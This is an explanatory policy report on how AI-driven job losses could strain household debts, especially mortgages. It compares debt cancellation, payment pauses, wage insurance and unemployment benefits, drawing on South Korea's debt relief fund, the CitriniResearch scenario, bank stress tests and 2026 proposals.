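The fund first cancelled debts in December 2025, writing off 1.1 trillion won owed by about 70,000 vulnerable people. It could not begin means tests until August 2026, when a change in the law let it collect information about debtors' income and property. *New Leap Fund Cancels 2.3 Trillion Won for 150,000 People* (Do, 2026) reports the first-round results that the government announced on November 30.

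The fund checked 437,000 people and cancelled the debts of 153,000 of them, about 35 percent. People qualified if they earned no more than 60 percent of the median income, owned nothing beyond what they needed for their livelihood, and had no more than two border crossings on record in the past five years. Officials compared each person's property in May 2025, before they announced the policy, with that person's property in July 2026, to catch anyone who had hidden assets. Collection will resume against people who earn more than 125 percent of the median or own more than they owe. Others who can't pay in full can have up to 80 percent of their principal cancelled through the counseling service.

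By the end of November 2026 the fund had bought 12.3 trillion won of debts and cancelled 6.2 trillion won owed by about 500,000 people, an average of 12.4 million won (about $8,000) each. That is several times the average in the American medical trials, and Korean collectors were often still pursuing the debts, so the benefits could be larger than in those trials. But a few months earlier, recipients had told the fund that debt relief alone was not enough, because frozen bank accounts and bad credit still made it hard to start again (Choi 2026, *New Leap Fund Beneficiaries Say Debt Relief Alone Is Not Enough*). They asked for help with unfreezing their accounts and returning to work.

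The fund offers nothing to someone who has just lost a job. A worker who stopped paying a loan in December 2026 would not reach the seven-year mark until December 2033. The counseling service offers similar cuts in principal after five years of default, but the government planned to keep that offer open for only three years from 2025.

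## Household debts at risk if AI displaces many workers

Workers who lost their jobs to AI would mostly start with loans they had always paid on time, unlike the debts South Korea's fund buys, which people stopped paying years ago. At the end of September 2026, US households owed a record $19.1 trillion and were up to date on 95 percent of it.

### What American households owe

The New York Fed's figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026), divide the total as follows:

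| Type of debt | Owed, end of September 2026 | Share of total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.37 trillion | 70 percent |
| Car loans | $1.73 trillion | 9 percent |
| Student loans | $1.66 trillion | 9 percent |
| Credit cards | $1.29 trillion | 7 percent |
| Home equity lines of credit | $0.48 trillion | 3 percent |
| Other, such as personal loans | about $0.58 trillion | 3 percent |

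The total was $520 billion higher than a year earlier. Home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against their homes as they need money, grew by $23 billion in the third quarter, the largest rise since 2005.

Households were behind on 5 percent of what they owed, up from 4.7 percent in the second quarter. Derby reports that this is similar to the pre-pandemic level and well below that of the financial crisis. During 2025, about 7.1 percent of credit card balances became seriously delinquent, compared with about 1.4 percent of mortgage balances, according to the National Association of Home Builders (2026). According to the New York Fed, about 55,000 people had a new foreclosure on their credit reports in the second quarter of 2026. Foreclosures rose again in the third quarter but remained below their pre-pandemic level.

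Most of the recent worsening in mortgages has been in lower-income zip codes, where about 3 percent of these loans were seriously delinquent in late 2025. New mortgages go mainly to people with excellent credit. McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, reports that a large majority of recent borrowers had credit scores above 760, on a scale that ends at 850, and that almost none scored below 620. He considers this careful lending a key reason not to compare today's housing market with the one that collapsed after 2006. The high scores make a repeat of 2008 seem less likely, but they reflect how borrowers handled past debts, not whether employers will still need their skills in five years.

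### What the job figures show so far

AI has not caused mass job loss in the United States. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year.

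Economists disagree about what these numbers mean. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics thinks the economy is at or near full employment, with too few workers to fill many new jobs, while others were alarmed. The jobs report doesn't show whether AI played any part, and retirement or lower immigration could also shrink the labor force. But the official unemployment rate is an incomplete guide to household debt, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed and still owe their mortgages.

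The clearest sign of damage comes from the payroll company ADP's records on millions of American workers, up to June 2026. Using these records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) put the gap for young workers at 16 percent.

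Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology companies and accounted for rising interest rates and remote work. It shrank when they controlled for education, and some of it predated generative AI. The researchers present the results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in unemployment. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those in earlier summers, when graduates look for their first jobs. Unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly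 two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure did not increase significantly either.

Both results could be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in programming is lower but unemployment is not higher. She may struggle to repay her student loan on the lower pay. The survey also includes far fewer young graduates than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest change.

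European evidence is similar. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, reports that employment has fallen among people starting their careers in exposed occupations but is stable overall. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others.

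Some of the damage may be to wages. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude models. In the occupations where people used AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $400 a month each, more than a quarter of a $1,499 mortgage payment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, a change in employment but not in base pay, so it is too early to say which effect is larger.

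So far, AI seems to have hurt mostly young or badly paid workers. Edlich and Slok found the largest wage effects in the lowest-paid quarter of workers and no significant effect on top earners. Few people in their early twenties have large mortgages, so on present evidence the debts most at risk from AI are student loans, car loans and credit cards, which already have higher delinquency rates than mortgages.

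### Why AI layoffs could reach the safest borrowers

Mortgages could be at risk if AI began to replace experienced professionals. CitriniResearch (2026), in *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, attributes past American mortgage crises to reckless lending, jumps in interest rates, or the collapse of one industry in one region. Layoffs caused by AI could produce a crisis without any of these causes, among borrowers who had made good down payments and documented their incomes, and whose loans were sound when made.

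Banks decide how much to lend for a mortgage largely from the borrower's current salary, which they assume will last for up to 30 years. Lawyers, accountants and software engineers qualify for large mortgages because their pay is high and has been steady. But much of their work consists of reading, writing and calculating, which AI models can increasingly do, so the jobs that qualified them for these loans may also make them easier to replace.

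Workers displaced by AI may not regain their old pay. After an ordinary recession, customers return and employers need the same kinds of workers again. Even in April 2020, most of the unemployed were on temporary layoff. But a company that has replaced its claims department with software has no reason to rehire the department when sales recover. The former staff may have to start at the bottom of another occupation, competing with everyone else laid off from their old industry.

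### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, the financial research firm CitriniResearch worked through this idea in an essay written as a memo from June 2028. The firm calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", so its figures for 2027 and 2028 are invented.

In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their October 2026 peak. With a labor force of roughly 170 million, that unemployment rate would mean more than ten million more unemployed people than in November 2026. The rate is close to the 10 percent the United States reached in October 2009, and the main difference from then is who has lost their jobs.

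In the essay's scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. One company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The laid-off workers buy less, so other companies' sales weaken, and those companies cut staff to protect their profits. Meanwhile, AI gets better and cheaper. Nothing in the process stops it, because the layoffs aren't caused by a temporary fall in demand.

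In CitriniResearch's scenario, high earners' savings hide the problem for two or three quarters, then new claims for unemployment benefits jump to 487,000 a week in the third quarter of 2027. CitriniResearch estimates that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. This looks high, because by its own figures white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of such spending. If 2 percent of them stopped spending entirely, the direct loss would be about 1.5 percent. A drop of 3 to 4 percent would require the best-paid people to lose their jobs first, or people who still have jobs to cut back out of fear.

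One character in the essay is a product manager who loses a $180,000 salary, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000 a year. Suppose she had a $700,000 mortgage at 6 percent. Her monthly payment of about $4,197 took 28 percent of her old pay of $15,000 a month. She now earns $3,750 a month before tax, which is less than the payment. HAMP aimed for payments of 31 percent of income, or about $1,163 a month for her. To reach that by reducing principal alone, the lender would have to cancel about $506,000 of the $700,000.

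By June 2028 in CitriniResearch's scenario, house prices have fallen in a year by 11 percent in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin. Families with credit scores of around 780 first keep paying their mortgages with credit cards, home equity lines and retirement savings. Delinquencies then rise in cities with many technology and finance workers, but are still well below their 2008 level when the essay ends. CitriniResearch worries that lenders can no longer rely on the incomes behind a $13 trillion mortgage market, which could make them lend less and push prices down further.

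The scenario's recession starts in 2027, so unemployment of 4 percent in late 2026 doesn't refute it. The essay lists home equity borrowing as an early warning sign, and such borrowing has risen a lot. That doesn't confirm the scenario, because owners also use these loans to renovate, or to raise cash while keeping an older mortgage with a low interest rate. Rising delinquencies among professionals in expensive cities would be better evidence, but for now mortgage trouble is growing mainly in poorer areas.

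### Citadel Securities' reply

Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher in early 2026 than a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. This is evidence against a collapse having already begun, but the scenario places the sharp fall in office job postings at the end of 2026.

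His argument about speed is stronger. Companies usually adopt a new technology slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when the technology itself improves fast. Replacing office workers on a large scale would also take far more computing power than companies use now. Greater demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop automating tasks that people could do for less. If the same number of jobs disappeared over 15 years instead of two, more workers with mortgages could retire, retrain or sell their homes before running out of money.

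Flight also argued that the scenario is wrong about total spending. The company in the essay's example spends $30 million less on wages, but $15 million of that goes to AI suppliers and the rest to profits or lower prices. The recipients can spend this money, invest it or pay tax on it. Lower prices leave customers with more to spend on other things, and new wants create new jobs. The scenario holds only if most of the money sits idle.

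Even if that reply is right about the economy, displaced borrowers could still be in trouble. Lichtenberg also reports a counterargument about the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. If something similar happened now, total spending could hold up because shareholders bought more, while a former product manager still couldn't pay her mortgage. Lower prices would not help her much with the mortgage, because her payment is fixed in dollars. As in the early 1930s, a general fall in prices and wages would make existing debts harder to repay. With inflation at 3.7 percent in late 2026, deflation is not an immediate danger.

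### A stress test of the safest mortgages

In *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) designed a stress test to estimate how a bank's loans would perform if AI weakened borrowers' ability to repay by eliminating their jobs or lowering their pay. They used invented loans whose features match the French home mortgage market and assessed the effect of AI on each borrower separately. Borrowers whom scoring models rate as safest tend to have stable jobs and high incomes, and those jobs are also the most exposed to AI.

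The researchers then calculated how much capital the bank would need as companies adopted more AI. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and regulators require less of it for loans that look safe. The requirement rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest. In an opinion article summarized in HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*, the same researchers argue that banks should therefore consider a borrower's occupation.

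A sixfold difference in capital does not mean six times as many extra defaults. Capital rules could produce a gap of that size even if AI raised everyone's risk equally. Under the international Basel rules, banks that use their own risk models hold enough capital against mortgages to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. The formula responds most strongly when the chance of default is low. For example, take two €200,000 mortgages on which the bank would lose 20 percent after a default, and suppose AI adds half a percentage point to each borrower's yearly risk:

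| Borrower | Yearly chance of default | Capital required | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.2 percent, rising to 0.7 | €1,280, rising to €3,150 | €1,870 |
| Risky | 10 percent, rising to 10.5 | €14,540, rising to €14,820 | €280 |

The increase is more than six times as large for the safe borrower, but the bank still needs far more capital for the risky one. A bank with many safe mortgages holds little capital against each, so it could run short of capital if many of them got worse at once.

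The test also can't show how likely these outcomes are. Its job losses are hypothetical, and its results depend on how the researchers convert exposure to AI into lost income. Exposure can also raise pay, if AI makes a lawyer more productive without replacing her. Edlich and Slok found that top earners had no significant losses by 2025, which suggests that the assumed damage has not yet begun, at least in the United States. The French results may not apply to American banks, since France has more generous unemployment benefits.

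### Temporary and permanent losses of income

The right relief for a laid-off borrower depends on whether the income comes back. The family in the first section has a $250,000 mortgage and pays $1,499 a month. If its earner lost a job that paid $5,000 a month before tax, then after a six-month pause in payments the family would owe about $257,600 and pay about $1,544 a month over a new 30-year term.

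| After the six-month pause | Monthly pay | Payment as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| New job at the old pay | $5,000 | 31 percent |
| New job at half the old pay | $2,500 | 62 percent |
| No job | None | Impossible to pay |

The pause works for the family in the first row because it has its old income again and can afford the extra $45 a month. A cut in principal would have kept benefiting the family long after it needed help.

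The family in the second row had a six-month gap followed by a permanent pay cut, and the pause dealt only with the gap. Stretching the loan to 40 years would lower the payment to about $1,417, still 57 percent of pay, and the interest alone would be $1,288. To get to 31 percent, the lender could write the loan down by about half, to $129,000, or apply HAMP's most generous terms, 2 percent interest over 40 years, for a payment of about $780. But HAMP lowered the rate for only five years, and this family would need the lower rate for the life of the loan. If the lender could otherwise earn 6 percent, the lower rate would cost it about $116,000, nearly as much as the write-down.

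A longer pause can leave the family in the third row worse off. If it made a 20 percent down payment, the house cost $312,500 and the family started with $62,500 of equity. After a two-year pause it would owe about $281,800. If house prices fell 10 percent over those two years, the house would be worth $281,250, slightly less than the loan. If the family had sold at the start, it would have kept most of its $62,500 after selling costs and could have used it for rent. For people whose income will not return, a short pause helps mainly by giving them time to sell without a foreclosure.

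In the first month after a layoff, a lender can't tell these families apart because they have all lost the same wage. The workers may not know which group they are in until they have looked for work for a while. State unemployment benefits in the United States usually last no more than 26 weeks, so they would run out at about the same time as a six-month pause. The product manager in the Citrini essay looked for work for six months before she started driving for Uber.

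## Arguments for and against a debt jubilee after mass job loss

A government that cancelled the mortgages of everyone who lost a job to AI would not have to predict who would find similar work. But it would give a windfall to people who were earning their old salary again within six months.

### What cancellation would cost

Suppose AI costs 8 million households their main wage, and each owes $250,000 on a mortgage with a payment of $1,499 a month, like the family in the first section. That is a severe shock but not an unheard-of one. Nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs in the 2008 financial crisis and 10 million lost their homes, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*. Cancelling the 8 million mortgages would wipe out $2 trillion of debt at face value, or about 15 percent of all US mortgage debt. Making the monthly payments for two years would cost much less:

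8 million × $1,499 × 24 ≈ $288 billion

| Help for 8 million households | Cost | What each household gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the mortgage | $2 trillion | No more payments |
| Pay the mortgage for two years | $288 billion | $1,499 a month, and about $6,300 off the balance by the end |
| Pay only the interest for two years | $240 billion | $1,250 a month, with the balance unchanged |
| Pay unemployment benefits of $450 a week for a year | $187 billion | About $1,950 a month to spend on anything |

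The $2 trillion overstates what cancellation would cost lenders, because some of these borrowers would have defaulted anyway. If 30 percent of them had defaulted and lenders had lost 40 percent of the balance each time, lenders would have lost $240 billion without cancellation. Cancellation would therefore cost them an additional $1.76 trillion.

The $288 billion estimate may also be too high. If half the households found similar work after a year and their payments stopped being covered, the cost would fall to $216 billion. The cheaper program's weakness is that people still out of work in the third year would owe the same $1,499 a month. But $2 trillion would cover all 8 million households' payments for almost 14 years.

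### Spending and foreclosures

Supporters of a jubilee argue that it would keep people spending, which protects the jobs of those who sell to them. A jobless family that no longer owes $1,499 a month will probably spend most of that money. If families spent 90 cents of each freed dollar, the 8 million households would spend about $130 billion more a year. Paying their mortgages for two years would free the same cash over that period at a seventh of the cost, so this argument supports lowering payments rather than cancelling debt. HAMP's principal forgiveness, which left payments unchanged, had no detectable effect on spending.

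Supporters' best answer to the HAMP result is that its borrowers still owed more than their homes were worth. Full cancellation would leave the family in the example with a $312,500 house and no mortgage. The family could sell the house and live on the money, or feel safe enough to spend its savings. No study in the United States has tested a mortgage write-down that large, so supporters could be right that it would do more. But full cancellation would have to do about seven times more per household to match the cheaper program.

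Cancellation prevents foreclosure more reliably than a pause, since a lender can't foreclose on a canceled mortgage. This matters most where layoffs are concentrated. An owner with equity can normally sell before running out of money, but if a city's main employers lay off thousands of people at once, many owners will be selling when there are few buyers. The family in the example put down 20 percent, so a 20 percent fall in the home's price would leave it with nothing even before selling costs.

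Most jobless owners would avoid default without help. If 30 percent of the 8 million would default, cancelling every mortgage would cost about $833,000 per default prevented. Covering two years of payments instead would cost $120,000 per default prevented, assuming that none of the defaults were merely delayed. Both figures exceed the $51,000 that the US housing department once estimated a foreclosure costs society, so preventing foreclosures alone can't justify either program. The main benefit goes to families who would otherwise cut back on other things to keep their homes.

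### Moving, retraining and unforeseen risk

Debt can make it harder for laid-off workers to retrain. A claims adjuster who wants to become a nurse may have to live on little pay for two years or more, and mortgage payments of $1,500 a month would alone cost $36,000 over two years. Debt can also stop people moving to where the jobs are, because owners who owe more than their home is worth have to find cash to sell it. Borrowers whose private student loans became uncollectable because of missing paperwork were more likely to move and to change jobs, and their incomes rose.

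But lenders had been suing those borrowers, while most newly laid-off workers are up to date on their loans. An owner with equity can already sell and move. Cancelling her mortgage might even give her a reason to stay in a town with no work, since a house with no payment is the cheapest place she could live. The farm moratoria of the 1930s similarly slowed people's move into better-paid jobs. Cash would help her retrain without tying her to the house.

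The fairness argument for a jubilee is stronger than the one about moving. An accountant who signed a 30-year mortgage in 2019 could not reasonably have planned for AI doing his job, and neither could his bank, yet under the contract he bears the first loss. He could not have bought insurance against his occupation disappearing, and a private insurer would be wary of selling it because so many customers would claim at once. The companies that replace workers with AI gain from the same change, so it seems fair for them to bear some of the loss.

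Even if all of that is true, debt relief may not be the right remedy. In Iceland and Hungary, a falling currency raised what people owed, and cutting the debt partly reversed the damage. Job loss takes away income and leaves the debt unchanged. The argument about unforeseen risk therefore supports wage insurance at least as well as it supports cancelling mortgages, and it applies equally to office workers who rent and have no mortgage to cancel. It also weakens with time, because someone who takes out a large mortgage in 2027 will have heard a good deal about the threat AI poses to office jobs.

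### Renters and lost pay

A mortgage jubilee distributes relief by how much people owe rather than how much help they need. Two laid-off colleagues who earned the same might each pay $1,499 a month for housing, one on a $250,000 mortgage and the other in rent. The jubilee would give the homeowner $250,000 and the renter nothing, although a landlord can usually evict a tenant faster than a lender can foreclose. A better-paid colleague with a $700,000 mortgage would get $700,000.

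A government could limit the unfairness by capping the relief, as Iceland did, and by helping with rent. Mortgage defaults lower neighbors' house prices and weaken banks, which some defenders of relief for debtors would cite in its favor, but missed rent also does wider harm because many landlords have mortgages of their own. A program with caps and rent payments becomes a kind of income support paid through lenders and landlords.

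Cancelling a debt also doesn't replace a wage. The mortgage took $1,500 of the family's old pay of $5,000 a month, so cancelling it makes up for only 30 percent of the lost income. A family with no income can't buy food or health insurance even if it owns its house outright. Debt cancellation and benefits do work well together. Benefits of $1,950 a month leave only about $450 after the mortgage, which few families could live on, but without the mortgage the full amount might cover most essentials.

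### Losses for banks, savers and taxpayers

Federal agencies or government-backed companies have promised to pay investors on about two-thirds of US mortgages if borrowers don't. If they kept that promise after $2 trillion of mortgages were cancelled, they would bear about $1.3 trillion of the loss, mostly at taxpayers' expense. Banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors would bear the remaining $670 billion or so.

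Banks in cities with many laid-off professionals would be the most likely to fail. Some of the displaced workers the jubilee was supposed to help would also lose pension savings.

Supporters reasonably reply that the state can compensate lenders, as India did, and spread the cost over decades. This removes the danger to banks but does not reduce the loss. It also lets the government choose who pays, and a tax on companies that profit from AI would be easier to defend than pension fund losses.

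### What the law allows

Under the *Blaisdell* decision, a state could probably order a payment pause but not a jubilee, because the Constitution's contracts clause still bars states from repudiating debts.

The Contracts Clause doesn't bind Congress, but the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property without just compensation. The Supreme Court relied on the Fifth Amendment in 1935 when it struck down the first Frazier-Lemke Act, a farm bankruptcy law. A federal law cancelling private mortgages would be much safer legally if it paid lenders fairly. Congress can also reduce debts through bankruptcy law, for example by letting judges cut a mortgage to the value of the home, though each borrower would need a separate bankruptcy case.

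Supporters can cite Congress's cancellation of gold clauses, which the Supreme Court allowed without compensation, but those lenders lost only a claim to extra dollars. Federal student loans are the easiest debts to cancel because the government is the creditor, though after *Biden v. Nebraska* a large cancellation also needs authorization from Congress. Lawsuits over any of these routes could last longer than a laid-off worker's savings.

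### How the unemployed rely on credit

If lenders fear that a government will cancel debts again, they may lend less, as some did after India's waiver and the moratoria of the 1930s. That would hurt the next people to lose their jobs, because borrowing is one of the main ways people get through unemployment. *Can the Unemployed Borrow?* (Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips, 2024) found that Americans keep significant access to credit after losing a job. People with unused credit borrow more after a layoff, while those with no credit left default and reduce their debts.

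Default also works as a loan. Someone who stops paying $300 a month on a credit card has $300 more each month for groceries, in effect borrowed from the bank. Phillips and Herkenhoff, in *What new administrative data reveals about access to consumer credit*, describe credit cards as a form of unemployment insurance. The bank sets the interest rate and the limit before the layoff, so in principle a customer who loses his job can still borrow on the terms he got while employed.

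Braxton and colleagues built a model to study how generous public benefits should be when people can borrow like this. *Can the Unemployed Borrow?*, an earlier version by Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips, puts the best replacement rate at 38.3 percent of lost wages, compared with 41.2 percent under current US policy. For someone who earned $900 a week, the benefit would be $345 instead of $371. The difference is small, but the model implies that credit partly substitutes for benefits.

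A jubilee could undo some of this if it scared lenders into cutting credit limits. Suppose a worker is short $1,950 a month after a layoff and has $10,000 of unused credit. That credit would cover the shortfall for about five months, or about two and a half if her bank had halved it after the last jubilee.

The result applies less well to mass displacement because the calculation describes a stable economy, where most people who lose a job find another and can repay. A displaced worker who borrows $10,000 and then finds a job at half the pay has more debt and less income to repay it. American card companies can also cut credit limits when they think customers have become riskier, and they would have good reason to do so if thousands of customers in one occupation were losing their jobs. The finding supports policies that avoid scaring lenders, but it gives little reason to expect credit cards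 to support people through a permanent loss of income.

Income support, by contrast, seems to increase lending. In the first draft of *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance*, Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2014) found that when unemployment benefits were more generous, lenders offered more credit, at lower interest rates, to low-income households at risk of layoff. Lenders worried less about default because borrowers would still have some income. In *Discussion of “Can the unemployed borrow?”*, Akey (2022) similarly interprets the model of Braxton and colleagues as showing that unemployment insurance lets banks extend credit more efficiently.

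### Unemployment insurance and foreclosures

*Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer* (Hsu, Matsa and Melzer, 2018), the final version of the same study, contains the best-known estimate of how benefits affect homeowners. It compares US states, some of which pay much more than others, and tracks changes in their rules over time. Unemployed people were less likely to default on their mortgages where benefits were more generous. From this, the study estimates that the extra federal benefits after 2008 prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures, a figure that covers 2008 to 2013 according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The comparable estimate for HAMP was about 600,000 by the end of 2012.

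They also concluded that making mortgages more affordable can reduce foreclosures even among severely underwater borrowers. That fits the evidence from HAMP that payments matter more than principal.

The figure of 1.3 million is uncertain. Kessler reanalyzed the study and argued that it had not properly separated the effect of benefits from that of each state's economy. If a state raises benefits when its economy is doing well, unemployed people there may default less because of the economy rather than the benefits. After he accounted for state economic conditions, the estimated effects became smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *UI Benefit Expansions and Local Financial Distress* instead criticizes the national total for multiplying the effect on one person by the size of the federal extensions, which leaves out any wider effects, such as a neighbor's house keeping its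 value.

An effect that is statistically indistinguishable from zero could still be substantial, and there are other reasons to think that benefits prevent default. The bank records that Ganong and Noel studied show incomes falling sharply just before people stop paying, so replacing some of that income would very likely help. The direction of the result is probably right, but the estimate is too uncertain to use in planning a budget.

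Benefits also reach renters, and they can help many more people than debt cancellation for the same money. The pandemic programs paid $850 billion to 53 million people, or about $16,000 each, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. At that rate, the $2 trillion needed to cancel 8 million mortgages would support about 125 million people.

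Unemployment benefits are hard to deliver when many people lose their jobs at once. In March 2020, new claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million a week, far above the previous record of 695,000. Evermore reports that nearly every state's computer system crashed, and that some states later stopped all payments temporarily to block fraudulent claims. An extra weekly payment that President Trump announced in August 2020 ran out of money within a month, before half the states had begun paying it. Cancelling a mortgage requires one change to a lender's records, so a jubilee would be simpler to run than unemployment benefits once a government had decided who qualified.

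Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* estimates that millions of workers whom AI may affect would not qualify for unemployment benefits. Its *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* objects that Congress designed the system for temporary losses of income, not for a lasting change in the kinds of work available. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist at the Yale Budget Lab replies that nobody knows which workers AI will displace, so a general program that already exists is a better choice than a new one for a particular group, though she accepts that it needs repair. One reader answered that benefits last only about half a year and offer nothing to a graduate who never got a first job.

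### Four designs

Several economists have proposed forms of relief that avoid some of these objections. Steve Keen, an Australian economist, has argued since the 2008 crisis for a "modern debt jubilee", in which the government would create money and pay everyone the same amount. Debtors would have to use the money to pay down their debts, while people without debts could keep it. In a later version, people without debts would have to buy new company shares. Lenders would get their money back early and lose only future interest.

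Keen's plan is fairer to renters, but it could leave a jobless homeowner with no cash. If everyone received $30,000, a renter could live on it for months. A homeowner's $30,000 would cut her mortgage from $250,000 to $220,000, but her monthly payment would stay at $1,499 unless the lender recalculated it, and even then it would fall by only $180. Paying $30,000 to each of roughly 270 million adults would also cost about $8 trillion, nearly all of it for people who still had jobs. The plan is better suited to Keen's aim of reducing private debt across the whole economy than to helping people who suddenly lose their jobs.

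Goodhart and Hudson would fund a cancellation mostly from a tax on land or property, which would keep lenders from going bankrupt. If the taxable property were worth $40 trillion, a tax of half a percent would raise $2 trillion in ten years. The owner of a $312,500 house would pay about $130 a month, so an owner who lost her job but had her mortgage cancelled would still be far better off. A retired neighbor who had paid off her house would have to pay the tax and get nothing. Land can't be moved abroad to escape a tax, but a land tax would miss much of the profit from AI, which would go to shareholders who own little land.

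A payment pause triggered by unemployment would target job loss more directly than a jubilee. When someone claimed unemployment benefits, the state could notify the lender, and payments would stop for a fixed period, so that taking a job didn't immediately bring back the full payments. The pause would miss anyone who can't claim benefits.

A bill in Congress would offer similar relief to federal workers and contractors. The Federal Employees Civil Relief Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in October 2025, would let them ask to postpone mortgage, rent and student loan payments during a government shutdown and for 30 days afterward, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Employees Civil Relief Act*. They would often have to go to court for it, which could be slow and expensive, according to an analysis on congress.wiki. A pause suits federal employees because they normally get their missed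 pay when the shutdown ends, whereas displaced workers have no such payment coming.

A pause could instead be the first stage of a longer program. A government might pay the 8 million mortgages for two years, at a cost of $288 billion, and then see who still needed help. If 2 million families had found work at only half their old pay, cutting their payments to 31 percent of income would mean cancelling about $114,000 of debt for each family, or roughly $229 billion in total. The two stages together would cost about $517 billion, a quarter of the cost of cancelling all the mortgages at the start. The drawback is moral hazard, since someone close to the cut-off might put off taking a better job until the write-down came through.

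In *House of Debt*, Mian and Sufi propose changing the mortgage contract itself. Payments on their "shared-responsibility mortgage" would fall when local house prices fall and recover when prices do. The payment on a $180,000 loan at 6 percent for a $200,000 house is about $1,079 a month. If local prices dropped by 20 percent, it would drop to about $863, and the debt would shrink in proportion. In return, the lender would get 5 percent of any gain when the owner sold. Because payments depend on a local price index, an owner can't lower them by neglecting the house or refusing to pay.

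This would support spending in a city with mass layoffs, and because lenders would have agreed to the risk in advance, lowering payments would not violate their contracts. But it insures against falling house prices, not job loss. In the Citrini scenario, San Francisco house prices fall 11 percent, which would lower the former product manager's payment from $4,197 to about $3,735, almost all of the $3,750 she earns before tax from driving. The design also would not help with the $13 trillion of existing mortgages.

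### Proposals for displaced workers in 2026

American politicians, companies and campaigners published many plans in 2026 for responding to AI-related job loss. The leading plans would help with income, training or jobs but would not reduce household debts.

Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, set out three levels of response to unemployment. At around 5 percent unemployment, it recommends savings accounts for workers and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who take worse jobs. At around 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and make monthly payments to people who had used them up. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, benefits would move toward the same amount for everyone, and the government might consider a universal basic income.

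None of the three levels includes relief from household debt. Wage insurance would come closest to helping with a mortgage. If it replaced half the lost pay of a worker whose monthly pay fell from $5,000 to $2,500, a $1,544 mortgage payment would take 41 percent of her income instead of 62 percent. Anthropic adds that a country with high inflation or a budget crisis should look for reforms that need no new spending, such as regulatory changes. A payment pause would be an obvious candidate, though the company doesn't mention one.

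Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend", which Axios reported in April 2026 (*Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*). In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores writes that payments would begin only if the economy crossed set thresholds, such as a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work. The money would come partly from a tax on tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use, and partly from rights to buy shares in AI companies. It would fund payments to Americans, training and education, and AI oversight. People could use the payments for debts, but Bores does not propose cancelling or pausing those debts.

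In August, three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax large AI companies 2 percent of the value of the tokens they sell or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as house building and child care. The sponsors' summary lists no debt relief (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). For someone who got one of these jobs, a steady wage would be worth more than a smaller mortgage.

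The National Employment Law Project's brief discusses one kind of debt, which the pandemic benefits created. Several states had asked people only once whether they were out of work because of Covid-19. In the fall of 2020, the Labor Department told those states that they needed a reason for every week. People who didn't reply were counted as overpaid, even if they had never received the question. States then demanded money back from people they had often paid correctly. The department later let states cancel such debts for whole groups, but only in two narrow circumstances. Evermore recommends rebuilding unemployment insurance and the public service that helps people find jobs.

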